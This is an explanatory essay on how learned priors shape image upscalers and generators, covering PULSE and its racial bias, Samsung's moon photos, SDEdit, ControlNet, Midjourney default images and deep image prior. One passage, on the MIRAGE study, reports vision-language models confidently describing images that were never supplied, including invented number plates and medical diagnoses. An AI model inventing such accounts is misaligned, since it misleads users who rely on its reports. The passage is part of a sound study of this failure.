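PULSE, the face upscaler from 2020, searches the faces that the generator StyleGAN can produce instead of a collection of photographs. It gives StyleGAN a random code, shrinks the resulting face to the size of the input and adjusts the code to reduce the difference between the two small pictures, which Menon and colleagues call the downscaling loss. After each adjustment, it returns the code to the surface of the sphere where the codes for realistic faces lie. Its 100 adjustments take about five seconds on one graphics processor.

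StyleGAN normally feeds the same code, a list of 512 numbers, into each of its 18 layers. Menon and colleagues could not match their inputs well that way, so they let the 18 copies differ, with a penalty that grows as the copies move apart. When they loosened the restrictions further, the results were generally unrealistic faces or not faces at all. Other researchers had let the copies vary freely and got a StyleGAN trained on faces to reproduce pictures of cats. The network can therefore produce other things, and PULSE's output stays limited to faces because PULSE restricts the codes.

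People soon tried PULSE on the Doom marine, the pixelated hero of a video game, and it produced a realistic human face. Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, a blog post from the time, points out that no unpixelated version of the marine's face exists.

The search could only have produced a face, because every picture it considers is a StyleGAN face. It uses the input only to rank these faces by their downscaling loss. Enlarging the marine by turning each pixel into a flat square would keep the artist's design, and the result would shrink back to the original exactly if the shrinking is plain averaging. But no latent code in the permitted region generates flat squares, so the search never tries them. If no face fits closely enough, the current program should report that it found no image. The first public version lacked this check and returned a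 face even when the search had failed.

The standard tests for upscalers also work against pixel art. Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate enlarged faces from 1 to 5, after showing them 20 examples of a 1, all enlarged into flat squares. This scoring makes sense for photographs of faces, but for pixel art it would give the lowest score to the version that preserves the picture.

The bedroom generator that filled in faces accurately had far more measured values than a tiny game character provides, and its search was not confined to a narrow region of codes, as PULSE's is. Such a small image is therefore unlikely to override PULSE's prior.

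Even for a real face, an output can match the input and still be inaccurate. In the tests with raters, PULSE enlarged faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels, and all its outputs met the limit on the downscaling loss. The raters gave them an average of 3.60, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. Bicubic interpolation, which produces a blur, scored 1.34. But it scored higher on pixel accuracy, with 23.40 dB against 22.01 dB for PULSE, which means PULSE had about 38% more squared error. Menon and colleagues do not consider this measure relevant to their aim, which was to produce plausible faces rather than recover the right one.

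### The photograph of Barack Obama

On 19 June 2020, a Twitter user named Bomze posted Face Depixelizer, an online demonstration of PULSE. The next day, another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a white man. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published Andrey Kurenkov's collection of the posts that followed. According to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, the engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness ran PULSE on his own computer and saw the same problem. Pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu also came out as white women.

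Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, blamed the training photographs. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, adding that the same system would make everyone look African if its training pictures came from Senegal. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that an analysis of part of the training set found far more white men and women than Black women. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, replied that dataset bias alone doesn't explain the harms.

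Other researchers objected that learning systems can amplify a small bias in their data, and that the outcome also depends on the architecture, training algorithm and loss function. LeCun replied that data was the main cause, though not the only one, in modern systems, which learn their own features. He preferred to address the bias by showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this would itself be an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell was concerned that blaming the data excuses designers from examining the assumptions in their algorithms.

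Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short statement of what a system is for and where it fails. When they looked for the cause of the bias, changing the radius of the sphere or trying many more random starting points seemed to have no effect. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 photographs per group and five attempts at each. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of the photographs of Black people, 83.4% of White people and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic people. White people had the second-lowest success rate of the seven groups, so failed searches are a poor explanation for outputs that look white.

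That left StyleGAN, whose faces showed White people 72.6% of the time and Black people 10.1% of the time in a study by Salminen and colleagues cited by Menon and colleagues. The model card describes the face version of PULSE as an art project that cannot identify anyone. According to the card, almost 90% of the faces in the field's standard test set are White, so researchers could easily overlook problems of this kind.

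The training photographs may not fully explain the bias in StyleGAN's output. Zentralwerkstatt reports that they were more diverse than the results suggested. It says Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White suspected mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN reproduces only part of the variety in its training data. It also reports that Mario Klingemann got slightly better results from a different starting point. This seems to conflict with what Menon and colleagues found, but neither side published figures for these experiments.

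### Majority and minority

A simple example separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Suppose that 90% of the training faces belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that the input image is too small to favour either group. The posterior probability is then also 90% for group A and 10% for group B.

A program that always returns the most probable group, A, makes the fewest errors but never returns B. If 1,000 people use it, in the same proportions as the training data, all 900 members of A come out correctly and all 100 members of B come out as A. Posterior sampling keeps B at 10% of the output, but it returns B regardless of who is in the photograph. On average, 90 members of A come out as B and 90 members of B come out as A, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 180.

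A little information may not change this. As with the grey and striped patches, the evidence has to outweigh the prior odds, so B becomes more likely than A only if the input fits B more than nine times as well as it fits A.

The choice of error measure also matters. El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested in the Twitter debate that a network trained on average error would make almost everyone look white, whereas one trained on median error might make more people look Black. In this example the effect would be the opposite, because a pixel-by-pixel average includes a 10% contribution from B, while a median ignores B if the two groups' pixel values are well separated.

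Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the argument on cats and dogs. They trained one StyleGAN2 generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and another on 80% cats and 20% dogs. For each generator, they took test pictures with the same mix of cats and dogs as its training set, shrank them, and enlarged them again with PULSE and with approximate posterior sampling. They used a classifier to count how many animals came out as the wrong species.

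| Cats in training data | Input size | PULSE, cats wrong | PULSE, dogs wrong | Sampling, cats wrong | Sampling, dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 × 1 | 113 of 125 | 58 of 500 | 102 of 125 | 106 of 500 |
| 20% | 8 × 8 | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% | 1 × 1 | 0 of 500 | 125 of 125 | 115 of 500 | 96 of 125 |
| 80% | 8 × 8 | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

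When the proportions of cats and dogs in the training data are reversed, PULSE turns dogs into cats instead of cats into dogs. This supports LeCun's Senegal example.

The algorithm also contributes to the bias toward the majority. In a test with 8 by 8 inputs and a generator trained mostly on dogs, 20% of the test animals were cats. PULSE produced 34 cats among 625 animals, or about 5%, while posterior sampling produced 114, or 18%. Both methods used the same generator, so the shortage of cats in its training data cannot explain the difference. A program that strictly returned the most probable answer would have made no errors on dogs with a 1 by 1 input. PULSE made 58, so it does not strictly do this, but its outputs favour the majority far more than random draws from the posterior would.

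Posterior sampling made more errors than PULSE in this test, 129 compared with 111. It got 56% of the cats wrong but only 12% of the dogs, because it made similar numbers of errors on each and there were fewer cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that when there is a majority group that can't be fully distinguished from the others using the input, no algorithm can both give every group the same error rate and keep each group's share of the output equal to its share of the input.

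They argue for a different standard, conditional proportional representation, under which each group's share of the outputs for a given input should match its share of the people whose photographs would shrink to that input. Posterior sampling is the only algorithm that achieves this for every possible grouping without being told what the groups are. This is useful for race, where the categories are in dispute. By contrast, a program with equal error rates for White and Asian people cannot also have equal rates when Asian people are divided into South Asians and East Asians, unless the two groups can be distinguished from the input. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) uses the same definitions to evaluate upscalers.

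The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the people who use the system. If half the users belong to B but only 10% of the training faces do, sampling will return B for 10% of uninformative inputs instead of half. Better data or a reweighted prior can correct that, but a better sampler can't. In the dispute over PULSE, LeCun was right that the data determine which group the system favours, but the algorithm can also make the imbalance much worse, as his critics argued.

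It is harder to say how much each contributed to the Obama picture. If StyleGAN's faces have the proportions that Salminen and colleagues found, sampling from an uninformative input would return someone who is not White in about 27% of runs. Jalal and colleagues also enlarged a photograph of Obama, and their method preserved his features better than PULSE did. But their posterior sampling used a different generator for faces, so the improvement may come partly from a different prior. They also caution against assigning a race to a person who does not exist, although they consider the pattern across many PULSE outputs strong evidence of bias.

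### A blurred moon on a monitor

People who take a photograph with a phone may not know that they are asking for invented detail, as PULSE's users did. Samsung introduced its Space Zoom feature with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020, and Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* says that the feature's sharp pictures of the moon drew suspicion immediately.

In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested how a Samsung phone photographs the moon. According to AppleInsider, the user downloaded a detailed picture of the moon, reduced it to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it to remove any remaining surface detail. The user then displayed the blurred picture on a monitor and photographed it from across the room with the phone's zoom. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) reports that the photograph contained detail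 that was not visible on the monitor.

The test works because the experimenter made the scene and knew what it contained. With the real moon, a sharp crater in the photograph might have come from the lens, from combining several exposures or from a learned prior. A faithful photograph of the monitor would have shown a blurry disc. The test does not show whether the added detail came from a stored picture or from a network that had learned what the moon looks like. TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy* quotes the user as saying that the moon pictures aren't "outright fabrications", though they aren't entirely genuine either. According to 9to5Google, an earlier test by the magazine Input in 2021 similarly found that AI was crucial to the result but that the phone did capture a picture of the moon.

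A prior works unusually well for the moon because the moon always turns nearly the same side towards the Earth. A system that recognises it can add craters that are roughly correct. Baker and Kanade imagined something similar when they wrote of recognising a person and looking up a stored photograph. When the phone adds the same craters to a picture of the monitor, they are false, because the blurred disc on the screen had none. The phone can't distinguish the disc from the real moon if both produce the same light on its sensor.

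In *A Noise Free Moon*, Treccani (2024) treats the case as one example of the noise removal that nearly every commercial smartphone now performs, and notes that researchers in photography and visual culture have given it little attention.

### Upscalers that label the picture first

Many recent upscalers also start by recognising what is in the picture. *Hallucination Score* (2025), by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, examines three of them, StableSR, PASD and SeeSR. All three are diffusion models guided by features or tags extracted from the low-resolution input. A tag is a word for something in the picture, such as "stone" or "bird". It steers the model towards the relevant part of its prior, so that it can give stone the texture of stone.

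However, the tag has to come from the blurry input, so it may be wrong. Suppose a grey patch has a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being feathers. A program that samples from the posterior would produce feathers in about three runs out of ten, and a user who ran it several times would see that the patch was ambiguous. If the program picks one tag first, it samples from a narrower distribution, p(x|y, c), where c is the tag. With the tag "bird", nearly every run adds feathers. These runs agree because they share a tag, so their agreement is not evidence about what the patch shows.

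*Hallucination Score* shows a SeeSR output with feathers on a stone. It identifies wrong information extracted from the input as a likely cause of such errors and reports several cases of this in these upscalers. The same mechanism could affect drawings and pixel art. If a pixelated character were tagged "man", the model would draw on what it has learned about pictures of men, while a tag such as "pixel art" might lead it to keep the squares. Unlike PULSE, these models are not limited to faces, so a drawing could in principle remain a drawing. The comparison in *Hallucination Score* does not test this because its test pictures come from a standard collection of photographs.

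Text in photographs is especially hard to upscale. When a blurred character could be a B or an 8, averaging the two produces an illegible smudge, which the reader can at least see is unreliable, while sampling produces a crisp B or 8 that may be wrong. The two characters differ by only a few pixels, so the wrong choice barely affects measures of pixel accuracy. *Hallucination Score* reports that current generative upscalers can change text completely and can turn a face into that of a different person. Baker and Kanade had obtained good results on printed text with a prior trained specifically for it, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from using one broad prior for everything.

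For these reasons, the researchers conclude that generative upscalers cannot yet be trusted with digital zoom on phones. They think visibly wrong detail would alienate users more than blur would. Some of the researchers work for Samsung, and their assessment came two years after the dispute over moon photos. They assessed published research models, not the software on any particular phone.

Maps combine text with thin lines that carry precise meanings, and very few look like photographs. In *Generative Upscale Hallucinations*, a post on Adobe's support forum, Another_ACR_User (2026) describes enlarging a map with Photoshop's Generative Upscale and Adobe's Firefly model. The enlarged map had new rivers, rerouted roads, reshaped mountains, and valleys in place of lakes. The user noticed the errors only on closer inspection and called the result a near "total disaster". Adobe employees asked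 for examples and forwarded the user's screenshots to the product team. This is one user's account of one map, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

The lakes are the most informative detail in the report. A lake usually covers many pixels, so if one turns into a valley, the enlarged map no longer matches the original. The upscaler has then changed recorded data as well as filling gaps. PULSE's downscaling loss penalises changes of this kind. Users can make a similar check by shrinking the enlarged map to its original size and comparing the two. An invented river could still pass this check, because it may be thin enough to disappear when the map is shrunk and so be consistent with the original.

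## What image generators do with abstract shapes, noise and meaningless prompts

An upscaler should preserve what its input records, but people who give a rough drawing to an image generator usually want it to replace most of the drawing, so that a few patches of colour become a convincing photograph. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) described a way to do this with an ordinary diffusion model and no extra training.

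The user supplies a picture, which Meng and colleagues call the guide. The program adds Gaussian noise to it, then runs the usual denoising process from there instead of from pure noise. The main setting, t₀, controls how much noise the program adds. At 0 the output is the guide itself, and at 1 it is a random sample unrelated to the guide. Values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides.

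Restoration methods such as DPS require a known forward operator, the function that turns the original image into the degraded one. Nobody knows the function that turns a photograph of a bedroom into somebody's painting of it. SDEdit doesn't need this function because the noise it adds hides most of the differences between a crude painting and a photograph with the same layout. The denoiser then treats the noisy painting as a noisy photograph. In Bayesian terms, the noisy painting is the measurement and the output is approximately a posterior sample.

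Meng and colleagues tested the method on users' coarse-stroke paintings of bedrooms. Its outputs were closer to the paintings than the outputs of four GAN-based methods, with a distance of 32.6 compared with 53.8 for the best of the four. Human raters also found them more realistic in 80 to 98% of comparisons. The model was trained on photographs of bedrooms, so only the style of the paintings was unfamiliar.

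### A plain blob at three noise levels

Suppose the guide is a dark oval on a pale background, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The oval covers 1,600 pixels and is 0.5 darker than its surroundings. If the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, each pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5/5 = 0.1, which is too low to detect the oval from a single pixel. But averaging the oval's 1,600 pixels divides the noise by √1,600 = 40, to 0.125, so the oval as a whole has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5/0.125 = 4.

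The table gives the same ratio at three noise levels and includes a faint texture that changes each of the oval's pixels by about 0.05.

| Standard deviation of noise | Whole oval | Faint texture across the oval | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For a ratio of r, the typical likelihood ratio between the correct version of a feature and the alternative is exp(r²/2). At the medium noise level, the noisy picture is exp(8), or about 3,000, times more likely if the image contains a dark oval than if it doesn't. It is only 1.08 times more likely if the oval is perfectly flat than if it is faintly textured. Flat surfaces are rare in photographs, so the prior easily outweighs that difference, and the model adds fur, stone grain or the weave of a cushion. The outline can also change, because adding two bumps of 25 pixels each,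 enough for a pair of ears, reduces the likelihood by a factor of only about 1.3. If the user feeds the result back in as a new guide, the fur and ears become part of the input.

At the low noise level, the evidence favors a flat surface by exp(200) to 1, so the output is still a flat oval. At the high level, the evidence favors there being an oval at all by only 1.08 to 1, and the output could be almost anything the model can generate.

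Meng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared distance between the output and the guide. The limit includes the term σ²d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of pixel values. When all values lie between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two images cannot exceed d, so the limit rules out no output once σ reaches 1, including at the noise levels where a blob turns into an object.

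A blank white guide strongly constrains brightness. In a 256 by 256 pixel greyscale picture, a uniform difference of 0.5 from mid-grey has a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.6 at the medium noise level, far higher than the oval's. Few photographs are that bright all over. Meng and colleagues note that even the closest realistic image may be far from an all-white guide, so users have to choose a large t₀ and accept a result that differs more from the guide.

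The effect of using random static as the guide depends on how much noise is added. Independent pixel values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 brings the total to 5.01, so the guide acts almost like a plain grey one. With added noise of 0.1, the total is about 0.31, three times the level the denoiser is set to remove, and much of the static is likely to remain in the image as texture.

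### Shapes that outlast the object

The calculation for the oval suggests that large features survive noise and small ones disappear, but photographs of real objects are more complicated. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and denoised them with a model that received no labels. With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. At about the midpoint of the 1,000-step noising process, the kind of object changed abruptly.

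Some small features survived this change. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and the headlights of a car became the armrests of a sofa. Sclocchi and colleagues used a separate classifier network to compare the originals with the outputs on 10,000 images. Similarity in the classifier's final layer, which identifies the object, dropped sharply near the midpoint. Similarity in its early layers, which respond to local features, declined gradually and ended higher.

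They explain this with a model in which an object consists of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and so on. Identifying the object requires recognising enough of these parts together. Past a certain noise level, the object can no longer be identified, although the noisy image still contains some evidence about individual parts. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) similarly finds that an accurate denoiser needs information from the whole image during a short middle stage of denoising, while nearby pixels are enough at other times.

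The dark oval does not depict any particular object. Its position and rough outline can survive medium noise, but nothing in the guide determines whether the model turns it into a cat or a boulder.

### What a prompt adds

In the SDEdit experiments, the training photographs limited which objects the model could produce. A model trained on bedrooms would probably turn the oval into a cushion or a lamp. General text-to-image models can produce many more subjects, and a prompt narrows the range.

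The usual technique is classifier-free guidance. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. In the form that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) give in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the program then uses

ε = ε_uc + β(ε_c − ε_uc)

Here ε_c is the estimate with the prompt, ε_uc is the estimate without it, and β is a weight the user chooses. By Tweedie's formula, the difference between the two estimates gives the direction of change that makes the prompt a more probable description of the picture. A β above 1 exaggerates this change, roughly as if the same prompt counted as evidence several times.

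Suppose the noisy oval fits a sleeping cat, a cushion and a boulder equally well, and their prior odds are 1 to 4 to 5. Without a prompt, one output in ten is a cat. If the prompt "a cat" is 50 times as probable for a picture of a cat as for the others, the share of cats rises to about 85%. Setting β to 2 squares the factor of 50 and raises the share to over 99%. The result still depends on the noise level. With little noise the flat oval stays whatever the prompt, and with a lot of noise the cat may appear anywhere.

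### Turning a spiral into a village

Zhang and colleagues introduced ControlNet, which makes a text-to-image model follow the lines or layout of a second picture. This picture can be a sketch, a human pose, a map of distances or an edge map, which has a line wherever brightness changes sharply. The model starts from pure noise, rather than from the picture as in SDEdit, and receives the picture as an additional input at every denoising step.

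To build a ControlNet, engineers freeze the denoiser of an existing model, Stable Diffusion in this case, and copy the part that analyses the noisy image. They train only the copy, which also receives the map. For one block of the network, the calculation is

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θ_z1); Θ_c); Θ_z2)

F(x; Θ) is the frozen block's output, c is the map in a form the network can use, and Θ_c are the weights of the copy. Z stands for connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. These layers contribute nothing at first, so the combined network behaves exactly like the original and training cannot begin by damaging it. In one run, the network suddenly began to follow the map after about 6,100 training steps.

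Zhang and colleagues also blanked out half of the text prompts during training, so the copy had to learn to recognise objects from the maps. These maps came from real pictures, so every line in the training data was the edge of something, unlike the lines of a spiral drawn on a computer.

If the user adds the prompt "a medieval village", the model has to produce an image that suits the caption and has edges along the spiral, such as a street winding up a hill. With the prompt "a seashell", the same lines can become the ridges of a shell. The edge map does not specify colour, lighting or what the lines surround. The village is therefore one scene the model can fit to a spiral, and is not evidence of what the spiral depicts, since the shell fits equally well.

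Something similar happens when the prompt does not describe the object. Zhang and colleagues gave the network ambiguous shapes with a prompt that asked only for a high-quality, detailed image, and wrote that the model seemed to try "to interpret input shapes". The model can do this without any notion of interpretation, because its training makes it much more likely to produce pictures of recognisable things, and it draws one whose edges roughly match the input shape.

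Another experiment suggests that the objects come from what the original model had learned. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the copied blocks with single small layers, the network could no longer interpret a sketch if the prompt was missing or vague. The full ControlNet worked in both cases, and also when the prompt conflicted with the sketch.

Generated pictures don't always keep the shapes in the input. In one test, the inputs were maps that divided a scene into labelled regions, such as sky and building. A separate program then identified the regions in the generated pictures. Their overlap with the original map averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 when the program analysed the real photographs. The program may be less reliable on generated pictures, which would explain some of the gap, but the generator probably also changed the layout.

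### Cats from a face generator

When a generator turns an abstract shape into a familiar object, it may be unable to produce the shape, or it may be able to but very unlikely to. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) provides a way to distinguish these cases. Abdal, Qin and Wonka searched the codes of a StyleGAN trained only on faces, much as PULSE does, for ones that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings.

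The face generator gave poor results when its 18 layers had to share one code, as they normally do. When each layer could have its own code, for a total of 9,216 numbers, the generator reproduced the cats, dogs, cars and paintings reasonably well, though less accurately than faces. The codes for these images were farther from the code for the average face than the codes for faces were. The distance was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 75 for dogs, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings.

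The network can represent these pictures but would almost never generate them on its own, because ordinary generation never gives the layers 18 different codes. A looser search than PULSE's might have kept more of the Doom marine's original design, but it would also have allowed many kinds of images that aren't faces.

The network still can't represent everything. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million colour values, far more than 9,216 numbers can set independently. When a face was moved 140 pixels to the right, the network reproduced it slightly less accurately than it reproduced cats on average, because it had learned from faces that were all in the same position.

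Traces of the face prior also appeared when Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two pictures that weren't faces. The halfway pictures contained the contours of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers build something like a face even for a car, and that the later layers cover it. The halfway pictures had no target to match, so nothing forced the later layers to cover the face.

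The wider range of codes also stops the network from repairing damaged pictures. When Abdal and colleagues removed the nose from a photograph, the reproduction had no nose either, because the program was designed to match the whole picture, including the damage.

### Midjourney's default images

A prompt can be as unfamiliar as a picture. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied images that the commercial generator Midjourney returns again and again for unrelated prompts. They call these default images, and they wrote 130 prompts that they expected to trigger them:

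- rare or invented names, such as Shelan Creswell
- corrupted words, such as "tractoajrte"
- web addresses
- Finnish and Tagalog words
- glitch tokens, which are strings known to cause odd behaviour in language models
- syllables and abbreviations

The researchers left out random strings of characters and emojis, which often produced default images too, because they wanted prompts that people might use in earnest. They also looked for terms that were missing or rare in an index of 5.8 billion captioned images. Midjourney's training data are secret, so a term's absence or rarity in this index is indirect evidence that the model had not learned it, and a few of the terms, such as YMCA, are well known.

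Midjourney 6.1 generated four images per prompt, 520 in total, all from the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Two of the researchers sorted the images by eye and found ten recurring types. One, which they named Lady-Birdhead, is a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat. Women, birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common across the set, often merged into a single figure.

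In smaller experiments, adding a style such as cubism changed the look of a default image but not its subject. When a longer prompt included familiar words, the model usually depicted those instead of the default image. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images, while older versions gave more abstract ones with some of the same motifs.

Changing the seed mattered more. The same prompt then produced different default images, which shared some motifs but might not look related to a viewer. If Midjourney uses classifier-free guidance, a prompt that means nothing to the model would leave its noise estimate almost the same as no prompt at all, so ε_c − ε_uc would be close to zero and multiplying it by β would add little. Two such prompts with the same starting noise would then lead to nearly the same picture. On this account, Lady-Birdhead is what the model produces from one particular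 sample of noise when the prompt has no effect. The motifs that recur with different seeds are better evidence about the prior than any single image.

Simonen and colleagues also searched 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made with prompts of up to 25 characters. A program grouped similar images and discarded groups whose prompts shared words or meanings. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, about 5% of the total. The researchers warn that this percentage doesn't measure how common default images are on Midjourney, because it depends on the short prompts and the thresholds they chose. None of the ten images from the first experiment was found, which they attribute to users' random seeds.

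Users don't always notice when a model has ignored a word. In one survey, 48 people rated a picture supposedly showing a woman with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in the prompt. Satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for a picture made from an unaltered prompt. It was only 2.6 for a picture where a nonsense word had replaced "leaves and flowers" and the change was easier to see, and 2.4 for a complete default image. The survey used only four pictures, all of different subjects, so it can't show how much of the difference in satisfaction was due to the pictures themselves.

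The study covers only Midjourney, a closed system that may rewrite prompts before its model receives them. The results therefore don't show how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

### Nonsense words that still mean something

Some invented words affect the picture. Daras and Dimakis, cited by Simonen and colleagues, found that the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" often made OpenAI's DALL-E 2 draw birds. A text encoder turns any string into numbers, and the numbers for an invented word may happen to be close to those for real words.

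*Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder designed to place an invented word between real words that sound like it. For example, a word that sounds like both "calf" and "cave" ends up between the two.

To test how Stable Diffusion handles an encoding that lies between two concepts, Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the encodings of random pairs of nouns in varying proportions and generated ten images per pair. With an equal mix, at least two of the ten images showed both concepts for 62% of the pairs. When the mix was 90% one noun, the figure was between 14% and 26%. Some blends put two things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave, and others merged them, as in an armoured spider. Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that two things are more likely to share a scene if they often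 appear together in photographs. If so, the model's prior affects even how it combines two ideas evoked by a meaningless word.

### Descriptions of missing images

AI systems that accept images and answer in text can also fall back on what is usual in their training data when an image is missing or uninformative, as image generators do. In a test in *What does Kiki look like?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o made up names for curved and jagged shapes. It gave the name "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 13 times for curved shapes and 12 times for jagged ones, so the shape had little influence on the name.

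*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about pictures in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without attaching any pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details over 60% of the time on average, without any sign of doubt. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The descriptions included specific number plates and expiry dates.

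The invented images were not typical of the real world. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin, 200 times each, without supplying any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total, and heart attacks and melanomas were prominent among them.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that standard training doesn't determine what a model should do when an image is missing, because it includes no such examples. The model may then answer as if it had seen the kind of image that its training makes likely for the question. Questions about skin photographs, for example, probably accompany suspicious moles more often in training data than in life. This prior over images given a question affects only the text the user sees, so it is little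 direct evidence of what an image generator would draw.

The wording of the request also changes the result. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70 to 80% of their usual scores on six standard tests of visual understanding when the images were missing. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and instructed to guess, although it had the same information in both cases.

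## Which parts of the prior come from the data and which from the network

When a diffusion model turns a dark oval into a cat, the cat is usually not copied from a training photograph. The training objective doesn't explain this, because a model that met it perfectly could only reproduce its training images (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024, *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*).

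For training images x₁ to x_N, the denoiser with the smallest possible squared error returns

D(xₜ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖xₜ − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here xₜ is the noisy image, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. This is the posterior average for a prior that contains only the N training images.

Suppose the only two training images are the grey patch (0.5 throughout) and the striped patch (0, 1, 0 and 1) from the camera example. The noisy patch is currently 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, so its squared distance is 0.23 from grey and 0.33 from stripes. When σ is 1, grey gets 51% of the weight and stripes get 49%. When σ is 0.1, grey gets over 99%. Each step towards the grey patch increases that patch's weight, so the process ends at exactly the grey patch and can never end at a mixture such as 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

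Anything new in the output therefore comes from the network's failure to fit the objective exactly. This failure could just as well produce rubbish. It often produces plausible pictures instead, which must have something to do with the network's inductive biases, the preferences its architecture and training algorithm give it for some solutions over others.

### Restoring a picture without training images

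Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, isolated the network's contribution by doing without training images altogether. They used a convolutional network, which computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer before and applies the same weights at every position. The weights θ started at random values, and the input z was a fixed block of random numbers. The only picture involved was the damaged one, y. A program then adjusted the weights to minimise

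‖A(f_θ(z)) − y‖²

where f_θ(z) is the network's output and also the restored image. For noise removal, the forward operator A leaves the image unchanged. PULSE keeps the weights of its network and searches for an input, whereas this method keeps the input and searches for weights.

Nothing in this formula describes what images look like. With about two million weights, the network can eventually reproduce almost any picture, including its noise. The prior comes from what the network fits first. Ulyanov and colleagues had it reproduce a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure static. The error fell much faster for the photograph, with or without noise, than for the shuffled pixels or the static. The shuffled version has the same colours as the photograph, so the network must fit the photograph faster because of how those colours are arranged.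 If the program stops early enough when fitting a noisy photograph, it reproduces most of the photograph and little of the noise.

On nine noisy colour images, the untrained network scored up to 31.00 dB, close to the 31.42 dB of a colour version of BM3D, the hand-designed denoiser. In fourfold upscaling of a standard test set, it scored 29.90 dB, compared with 28.43 dB for bicubic interpolation and 32.10 dB for a network trained on a large dataset. That is 40% of the way from bicubic interpolation to the trained network in decibels, and the figure was similar on a second test set.

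The network has no knowledge of subjects. It filled large holes with texture from the rest of the picture, and Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to complete a face with a missing part. This can help with unfamiliar images, because the network has no learned faces to add where they don't belong. In one example, after 2,400 adjustments the network had removed the blocks and halos that JPEG compression left in a cartoon, but after 50,000 it had reproduced them.

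Deeper networks filled holes better, but adding skip connections, which pass early results directly to later layers, made the results much worse. Convolution isn't essential. *Deep Decoder* (2018) describes an untrained network without convolutions that matched the deep image prior at fourfold upscaling and was slightly worse at filling holes.

Recent work has concentrated on when to stop. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program could stop at nearly the best moment if it had two copies of the damaged image with independent noise. The copies share the picture but not the noise, so a network that keeps getting closer to one while moving away from the other has begun to fit noise. A second copy is rarely available, so the method constructs a substitute from the first. *Deep Spectral Prior* (Cheng, Zeng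 and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the output with the measurement at each frequency. It reports that this suppresses fine-grained noise without early stopping and gives better results than the original deep image prior.

### Two networks that never saw the same face

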